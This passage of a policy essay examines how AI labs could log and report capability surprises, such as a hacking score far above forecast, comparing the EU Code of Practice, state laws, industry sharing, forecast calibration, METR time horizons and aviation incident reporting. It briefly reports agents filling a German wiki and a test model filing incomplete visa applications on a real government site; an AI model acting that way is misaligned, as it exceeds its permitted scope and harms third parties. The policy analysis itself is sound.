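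The European Union's rules on serious incidents also apply once harm or a breach has occurred. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They send these reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

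Even strange behaviour may not clearly fit these categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes OpenAI's agents filling a German wiki as neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm. A test score affects no one outside the lab, so it is even further from both.

### The European Code's forecasts

The Code nevertheless comes closer than the other documents to requiring a forecast. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in their safety frameworks and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They send the framework to the AI Office.

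This is an internal forecast that a regulator can read. If a company estimates that it will reach the next tier in 2028 and does so in early 2027, the AI Office can see the error. It would see much less in the hacking example, because the forecast is about tiers and a jump from 40% to 75% within one tier would not contradict it. Reaching a tier early also does not count as a serious incident.

Under the Code, the safety margin a company uses to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable should also allow for uncertainty in its assessment. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of that uncertainty, so a developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models should leave a larger margin. But the Code gives no formula, and a company can hardly apply the idea unless it has kept its old assessments and compared them with what happened.

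The provision most likely to affect the example lab concerns Model Reports, in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include new tools or more inference compute that materially change what the model can do, serious incidents or near-misses involving the model or a similar one, and other evidence that the risk assessment was materially wrong. For a company's most capable models on the market, the Code generally calls for an update at least every six months.

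Suppose the lab told the AI Office that ordinary safeguards were enough because its model could solve only 40% of the hacking problems, and then released it. Three months later, customers connect the model to better software and it solves 75%. The lab would have to update its report, even though nobody has been hurt and the model has not malfunctioned. If the report had shown that the safeguards were adequate even at a score of 80%, the same surprise might not require an update. The Code therefore covers surprises that undermine the case for safety, but not those that don't, such as unexpected skill at chess.

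Its main weakness here is that a Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so there is usually no report to update if the surprise comes during training or early internal use. The lab could put the 75% into its first report without mentioning that its staff had worked with the model for a month while thinking it was much weaker.

### The coming American standards

Upcoming standards in the United States might require companies to keep such records. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The standards, which will set minimum requirements for these companies' internal controls, are due by January 31, 2027.

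An internal control is a procedure a company uses to check its own work, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. Keeping a dated forecast and comparing it with the test result would fit that description well, and an auditor could check it without judging whether the model was dangerous. It is unknown whether the standards will require anything like this.

### Voluntary sharing or a duty to report

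The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's association, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that formal reports to authorities should follow specific events that meet clear definitions. It says that less severe incidents, near-misses and precursors can still matter for safety, but that voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reporting at bringing them to light.

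The Forum argues that broad or vague definitions would produce so many reports that authorities might overlook the important ones, and that companies would interpret the rules differently, making their reports hard to compare. It says mandatory rules could also discourage candour, because if telling another company about a worrying result automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, lawyers would advise saying less. The Forum also warns that reports will be unreliable if short deadlines require companies to explain the cause before they have found it.

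The Forum already has a channel through which a developer could share the hacking score. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are offensive hacking, acting autonomously, and skills related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. So far the Forum has piloted sharing among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving evaluations or safeguards.

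Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, this agreement covers a dangerous skill even without harm or misbehaviour. A member could tell the others that its model scored 75% when its usual methods had predicted 40%. The warning might help them avoid the same error, especially if they were training similar models. But the agreement is voluntary, and its description of a capability of concern doesn't mention forecasts. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has shared a surprise like this one.

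Others want governments to receive reports of dangerous capabilities more regularly. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a system for reporting "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for both good and harm. A developer or researcher who found one would report it to a government coordinator, which would quickly pass the information to agencies that could prepare defences. The proposal borrows from how security researchers disclose software flaws. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues likewise argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and independent experts.

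The IAPS proposal starts from how dangerous a capability is, so it too would treat a 75% result the same whether or not the developer had forecast it. That makes sense if the aim is to warn hospitals and power companies, which need to know what an attacker could do with the model. A missed forecast is also a reason to doubt the developer's estimates for its other models, which matters mainly to other developers and to anyone who supervises the lab.

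Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes near-misses, so it would cover more events than the state laws do. It would probably still exclude the score on its own, because a precursor is not yet a near-miss. The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries found clear gaps in how they learn from incidents and exchange information about risks across borders. It recommends coordinated reporting so that individual findings help protect other platforms, sectors and regions.

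The Frontier Model Forum is right that a regulator has little use for chess scores. But its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. Its preferred channel also has the weakness that kept United Airlines' warning from reaching TWA in 1974. A member might tell five other companies about a forecasting error but not the authorities responsible for protecting the public, and a month later a developer outside the Forum could make the same error.

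The table applies each document to a score of 75% against a forecast of 40%, with no harm and no misbehaviour.

| Document | Is the forecast miss alone enough? | What could bring the score in | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | A large rise in certain risks, or AI-driven progress at double the expected rate | Staff, the board and the public |
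| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, though an unexpected gain can prompt an assessment | Evidence that the model may have reached a threshold | An internal committee |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | Classification as an incident, or failure of the reasons for accepting the risk | Internal teams, and authorities if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | No | Misbehaviour that reveals the skill | The public |
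| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | No | A safety argument that assumed a weaker model | Internal reviewers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | An alert threshold or critical level | Internal teams, possibly governments |
| California's SB 53 | No | A changed assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services |
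| EU Code of Practice | No | A justification for accepting the risk that no longer holds | AI Office |
| US internal-control standards | Not yet known | Not yet known | Possibly outside auditors |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No duty, but a member may share it | A capability of concern | Other member companies |

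## What a record of surprises would show about a lab's forecasting

Suppose the example lab does more than any of these rules require and publishes every case in which a model scored above its forecast range, for a total of five. Suppose also that the lab gave each result a 10% chance of landing above the range. If it made 20 forecasts, about two results should have landed above the range, so five is a bad sign. If it made 200, about 20 should have, and five suggests that its ranges are much too wide. Readers can't tell which from the list, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true and so doesn't show how many the lab made.

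### Calibration, bias and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. This means that about nine in ten of her 90% ranges contain the result.

Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. Suppose two labs each make 40 forecasts with 90% ranges, and each misses eight times when it should have missed about four. The first lab has four results above its ranges and four below, so it is probably overconfident and should widen its ranges. The second has all eight above, so its forecasts are too low and it should raise them. This is the more dangerous problem, because a low forecast can leave a model with weak safeguards. Nobody could tell the two labs apart without also recording results below the ranges.

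Sharpness is how narrow the forecast ranges are. A forecaster who always predicts a hacking score between 5% and 95% will rarely be wrong, but a safety team can't plan around such a wide range. Readers can judge sharpness from the forecasts alone, but they need the results to judge calibration and bias. The aim is to give the narrowest ranges that are still calibrated.

### Testing for forecasts that are too low

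Take the lab with 20 forecasts, and assume for now that they are independent. If each result really has a 10% chance of landing above its range, the chance of five or more exceedances is

$$P(X \geq 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{20-k} \approx 0.04$$

The lab could therefore decide in advance that its forecasting needs fixing if five results exceed its forecasts. A lab with good forecasts would get a false alarm only about 4% of the time.

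The test is much worse at catching bad forecasts. If the true exceedance rate is 25%, two and a half times what the lab claims, the lab will reach five exceedances only about 59% of the time and will otherwise pass. With 50 forecasts and an alarm at ten exceedances, false alarms fall to about 2.5% and the chance of catching the same 25% rate rises to 84%.

A lab can learn more from 20 forecasts by using the size of every error than by counting exceedances. If the errors follow bell curves and every forecast is too low by the same number of standard deviations, averaging the standardised errors detects the 25% fault about 84% of the time, with the same 4% rate of false alarms. Counting exceedances scores a result just inside the range as a complete success, so it misses the evidence that results keep landing near the top.

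### Few models and shared errors

A lab has far fewer results to check than a bank does. If it trains four large models a year and makes one important forecast for each, it will need five years to collect 20 results. By then it will probably have changed its training methods, its tests and many of its forecasters.

A lab could reach 20 forecasts in one year by making five for each model, but the errors for each model would be correlated, as benchmark results usually are. In the extreme case, either all five results for a model exceed their ranges or none do, so one model that exceeds them is enough to set off the alarm. A lab with good forecasts would then get a false alarm 34% of the time instead of 4%.

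Real errors fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent forecasts that a record is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where n is the total number of forecasts, m is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between exceedances for the same model. With n = 20, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the record is worth about seven independent forecasts.

Forecasters outside the labs have the same problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources, and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale. Forecasts that extend the same benchmark's trend can therefore all fail together.

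With so few models, a lab shouldn't wait for a test to pass or fail. It can update its opinion after each one. Suppose it starts out thinking that its true exceedance rate is equally likely to be 10% or 25%, and makes one main forecast for each of four models. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the higher rate is the true one:

| Exceedances in four models | Probability that the true rate is 25% |
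|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 93% |

After two exceedances, a lab that is 81% sure its forecasts run low has good reason to add a safety margin to its next forecast, though it doesn't have proof. The exact figures depend on the two rates the lab considered and on its initial assumption that both were equally likely.

### Padding and the interval score

If every exceedance means paperwork and awkward questions, forecasters will learn to avoid exceedances, most easily by padding their forecasts with wider ranges than they believe. A forecaster who privately expects a score between 30% and 50% might write down 0% to 80%. Scores would then rarely exceed her forecasts, so counting exceedances would make her look like an excellent forecaster.

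The interval score makes padding costly by charging a forecaster for the width of her range as well as for her misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the result x with probability 1 − α, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - x,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x - u,\ 0)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the width of the range. The other terms are zero unless the result falls outside the range, in which case they add a penalty for each point by which the forecast missed. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 per point.

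Suppose a forecaster gives ten 90% ranges, each 20 points wide, and one result lands 10 points above its range. The widths add up to 200 and the miss adds another 200, for an average of 40 per forecast. A colleague who pads every range to 80 points has no misses but averages 80, which is twice as bad. But if the miss had been by more than 30 points, the padded ranges would have scored better. Narrow ranges therefore improve the score only when the forecaster is accurate enough to justify them.

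A forecaster scores best on average by giving her honest 90% range. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 if the result is above the new top. The change is worth making only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. Her best top is therefore the point where she sees a 5% chance of a higher result. By the same reasoning, her best bottom is the point where she sees a 5% chance of a lower one, which leaves a 90% chance that the result is in between.

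One forecast isn't enough to judge how well a lab forecasts. The example lab's range of 25% to 55% was 30 points wide, and the score of 75% missed it by 20 points. Its interval score, where lower is better, is therefore 430, with 30 for the width and 400 for the miss. A forecast of "between 0% and 100%" would have scored 100. But if the lab's next nine results fall inside ranges of the same width, its average drops to 70, while the 0% to 100% forecast still averages 100.

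The score also doesn't show whether a test was easy to predict. A lab with an average of 40 on a stable benchmark may be worse at forecasting than a lab with an average of 60 on a new benchmark. A fairer comparison is to score a simple method, such as extending the trend in earlier models, on the same results and see whether the lab's forecasters beat it. The score also won't stop forecasters from padding their forecasts if managers ignore it and count exceedances instead.

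### How people have done at forecasting AI

No lab has published a record like this, but forecasters outside the labs have produced a partial one. It suggests that forecasts of AI progress tend to be too low, though people have mostly written about the forecasts that were too low.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 67.5%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

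The repeated error in one direction is good evidence of bias, but it is weaker than it looks because both benchmarks improved as companies trained larger models with better methods. Anyone who underestimated that trend would have been wrong about both.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the contests to argue that AI has repeatedly surprised experts. It adds cases such as FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics on which OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. The paper lists surprises without giving the total number of forecasts. It cites no range that anyone had forecast for FrontierMath, and doesn't count predictions of fast progress that failed.

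Some forecasts did fail. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant models succeeding about half the time, by August, on software tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was faster than in earlier years, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible. Even this example can't be used in a calibration test, because he gave no probability for the possibility he described.

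### Statistical forecasts

Forecasts that extend a trend can still be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and forecasts progress on that scale. In a check against past data, its forecasts would have underestimated the most recent year of progress. Including older models in the fit made the underestimate worse, because earlier progress was slower.

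*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed attempt. It compares six ways of predicting leading models' benchmark scores. The method used for its main forecasts first fits a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from users choosing the better of two models' answers. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

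The methods were tested on 38 existing models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. For the leading models, the Elo method had a root-mean-square error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. The best method, which replaced Elo with a summary of scores on other benchmarks, had an error of 8.2 points, but the scores it needed weren't public for all the leading models.

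Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks. They assume a simple setup for the low forecasts and the best publicly reported setup for the high ones.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | – |

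These forecasts have dates and specify tests, but the backtest errors are a poor guide to how far off the forecasts will be, because some of the backtest periods were only two months long and the forecasts were made almost a year ahead.

Elicitation can also shift a model's score by more than the typical backtest error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with the simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points, or about three times the typical error. Whoever scores the forecasts could therefore change the verdict by choosing which setup counts.

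The paper gives 95% ranges for when models will reach certain scores. The range for 90% on SWE-Bench Verified with strong elicitation is October 2025 to September 2027. The range for expert level on RE-Bench is August 2025 to May 2033. That range of almost eight years may honestly reflect what the forecasters knew, but it is so wide that they would deserve little credit for being right.

Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method ignored recent gains from inference compute and might therefore be too conservative. A lab should log this kind of warning beside the forecast. If a model then exceeds the forecast, readers can see that the forecasters knew about the problem but had not worked out how to account for it.

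### METR's time horizons

The most widely followed trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which measures how long a task a model can handle. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and hacking tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log h - \log t)}}$$

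Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish much faster than people do.

The paper that introduced the measure, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR, put the leading models at about 50 minutes in March 2025. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, although the paper noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Rounding the starting point to an hour and extending the seven-month trend over the 20 months to November 2026 gives

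$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks, almost four times the extrapolated figure. Horizons would have to double about every 4.2 months to grow from one hour to 27 in 20 months.

A forecast based on the seven-month trend would have been much too low. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can change the results substantially. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026).

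The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It needed longer tasks to measure stronger models, so the comparison over time has a break in it.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in these times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate. The conclusion that progress outpaced the old trend is therefore more reliable than the 27-hour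 figure. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The old seven-month trend includes that easy stretch, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected progress to slow down. Progress sped up instead, which makes the miss more surprising.

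A good forecast of time horizons might still be a poor forecast of what models can do in ordinary work. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures has accelerated since the first reasoning models, but the acceleration may apply mainly to programming and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's update also had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap must come from the different tasks, but a lab that forecasts only benchmark results would never discover the gap.

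### A forecast that looked wrong too early

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extending the old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She allowed for faster recent progress and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that by the end of the year horizons would exceed 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks METR used, if anyone could still measure them.

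The 27 hours METR reported in November is within her original range and close to the median. A list of surprises compiled in March would probably have counted her January forecast as a failure, but by November that forecast looked more accurate than the one that replaced it.

It is too early to call either forecast right. The year isn't over, the 27-hour figure comes from harder tasks than she had in mind, and she had doubted that METR could keep up with the models. But a lab that overwrote the January forecast in March would have lost what may be the better of the two.

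### What outsiders could learn from a lab's record

If a lab published all its forecasts and results, outsiders could see whether it tends to guess low and by how much. Suppose 20 hacking scores have averaged 15 points above the lab's central forecasts. A reader who sees a new forecast of 40% should expect something closer to 55%, and a regulator could ask why the lab based its safeguards on a lower score.

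Outsiders could also check forecasts about thresholds, but they would detect only large errors. Suppose a lab gives each of ten models a 5% chance of reaching a dangerous level. If those probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent, at least two models will reach it about 9% of the time, and at least three only about 1% of the time. The lab could therefore plausibly blame bad luck until a third model reached the level.

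Results alone don't allow any of this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time on December 4, 2026. OpenAI had published its own curve the month before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders can now extend the curves to make their own forecasts, but they still can't tell whether a model surprised Anthropic, because the curve doesn't include the company's predictions. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, where forecasters may most need help.

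Sometimes the forecast is public but the evidence about the outcome isn't. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They called this "very unexpected". One of them had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. They all now thought it would probably happen in 2027.

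Readers can see exactly how the forecasters changed their minds but can't check most of the evidence behind the change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true figure was 1.3, the surprise the forecasters reacted to may have been mostly measurement error.

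Even a complete record would not let outsiders fully judge a lab's forecasting, because the lab could fill it with easy forecasts about small variations of one model, or keep its real forecasts private and publish cautious ones. Readers could partly guard against this by looking only at forecasts that affected the choice of safeguards, but they would have to trust the lab to say which ones those were.

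A good record also wouldn't show how well the lab will forecast after it changes its training method. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through pretraining, and warned that the move to reasoning models might invalidate their predictions.

A record of surprises would also not show whether the lab acted on its forecasts, since a lab can correctly predict that a model will score 75% on a hacking test and still prepare for one that scores 40%.

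## What reporting would cost and how a rule could be written

A lab that records its surprises has to pay people to write and check the entries, and a competitor or a court may later read them. AI companies have little experience with these expenses and risks, but other industries have a great deal. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their comparison is useful evidence about which reporting designs fail, though they did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis for AI.

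They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA opened in 1976 after the TWA crash, the best example of voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else can use it to report something unsafe, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum reasonably worries that a broad rule would bury the important reports, but aviation handles far more reports than AI labs would produce. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System usually receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Few need an urgent response. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

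According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts look at each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for detailed analysis, and warn whoever can fix the problem. NASA estimates the time involved at about 30 minutes per report, or 50,000 hours a year (General Aviation News, 2025), which is roughly the working time of 25 people.

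AI surprises would be rarer but slower to check. Suppose a lab makes eight important forecasts for each of 12 model versions a year, all with 90% ranges. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about five of the 96 results will land above their ranges by chance. Staff might need 20 working days to rerun each test, read transcripts and look for contamination, or about 100 days a year in total, which is less than half of one person's time. If a quarter of the results exceeded their ranges, the checks would take 480 days, or about two full-time jobs, but forecasts that poor would justify the extra work.

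A public authority doesn't need to see all of these. Wei and Heim describe how national nuclear reporting systems pass only the more widely useful reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A lab could likewise keep its own log and send only the more widely useful entries to a regulator.

### Surprises that look like successes

If a rule asks staff to report whatever worries them, they will probably leave out many surprises. A pilot who descends too early usually realises at some point that something went wrong, but a researcher whose model beats its forecast by 20 points may be pleased and see no warning in it. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that colleagues won't see one either.

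Voluntary reporting also works only if companies think it is worthwhile. The US rail regulator copied the aviation system and again had NASA receive the reports. Only 23 of 800 railroads joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

If a lab records its forecast in a database before the test, software can open a log entry whenever the result falls outside the forecast range, so reporting doesn't have to depend on people's sense of danger. This won't work for a skill that nobody forecast, so any employee or outside tester should also be able to open an entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of failures in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

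### Lawsuits and penalties

People and companies often say they don't report incidents because they fear legal liability. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would defeat the purpose of a log.

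One of the two protections aviation offers is confidentiality. NASA removes names and other identifying details, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

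The other protection is limited immunity. The FAA can't use the reports in enforcement, but it may learn of a violation in some other way and find that the pilot broke the rules. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases where there is evidence that the pilot is not competent to fly. Limited immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes quickly.

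An AI lab would need a different kind of protection, because missing a forecast breaks no rule and there is usually no penalty to waive. The lab is more likely to fear that someone will use its report after an accident to prove that it knew its model was dangerous. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They suggest modelling these on safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation, and adding legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

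A badly written safe harbour could let a lab report a surprise, change nothing, and escape responsibility for the harm that followed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional version, in which a company can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Some serious or bad-faith cases get no protection. A law on capability surprises could also protect the report but not the test results behind it, so that an injured person could still prove what the model could do. The FAA makes a similar distinction when it acts on violations it discovers independently.

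### What governments have adopted since 2024

By November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Legal protection for companies that report has developed more slowly, and governments have done more to keep reports confidential than to grant immunity.

California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters reports that the exemption also covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and reports from employees. But the state can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The exemption makes it harder for journalists and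 competitors to get a report, but it does not protect developers from fines or lawsuits.

The European Union already has a stronger template in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, provides for non-punitive treatment of reporters, and requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach could support incident reporting under the EU's AI Act.

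The US government began to design a reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, reports that the task force also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limiting liability in this way is close to what Kolt and colleagues proposed, but it is only a recommendation and may not cover a surprising test score.

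A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would be more relevant to the score because it would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still lists safe harbours and near-miss reporting among the work to be done.

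### Trade secrets and dangerous skills

A large surprise can reveal to competitors that a new training method works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies under-report when they fear exposing intellectual property, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see details of how a developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute information to receive any. An incident report would describe the hazardous use of a model but leave out the model's design, training methods, computing power and data.

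Reporting without revealing secrets is harder for a capability surprise, because the reason the forecast failed may be secret. But a lab could probably say that training on coding tasks had raised hacking skill more than expected, without explaining how it did the training. Other labs would then know to check their own forecasts.

Removing the lab's name from a report would hide its identity less effectively than removing a reporter's name does in aviation, where many thousands of people might have written a given report. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it used. They propose that trusted government bodies receive the named version anyway.

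A report could also help an attacker, depending on what it includes. A test's name and a score reveal much less than a transcript of a working attack, so a lab can report the score widely and limit the transcript to people who need it to prepare defences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for safeguards, between information about how a developer aligns its models, which generally reveals no specific weakness, and details of its internal monitoring, which could.

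### Labs that stop forecasting

If a reporting rule covers only labs that make forecasts, the easiest way to avoid reporting is to make none. This is the most serious objection, because the rule could eliminate the forecasts it depends on. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the same concern about companies' scrutiny of their own internal practices.

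Companies do exploit gaps like this. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and research cited by Wei and Heim found that companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

A rule could close the equivalent loophole by requiring forecasts for a short list of tests and counting a missing forecast as a miss, much as the Basel rules treat a day on which a bank can't calculate its forecast. If a miss leads to a retest and a review, while a missing or altered forecast leads to a penalty, a lab is better off making an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong than withholding or altering one. Labs could still pad their forecasts, so the lab's supervisor should also check how wide the forecast ranges are.

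### The choices in a rule

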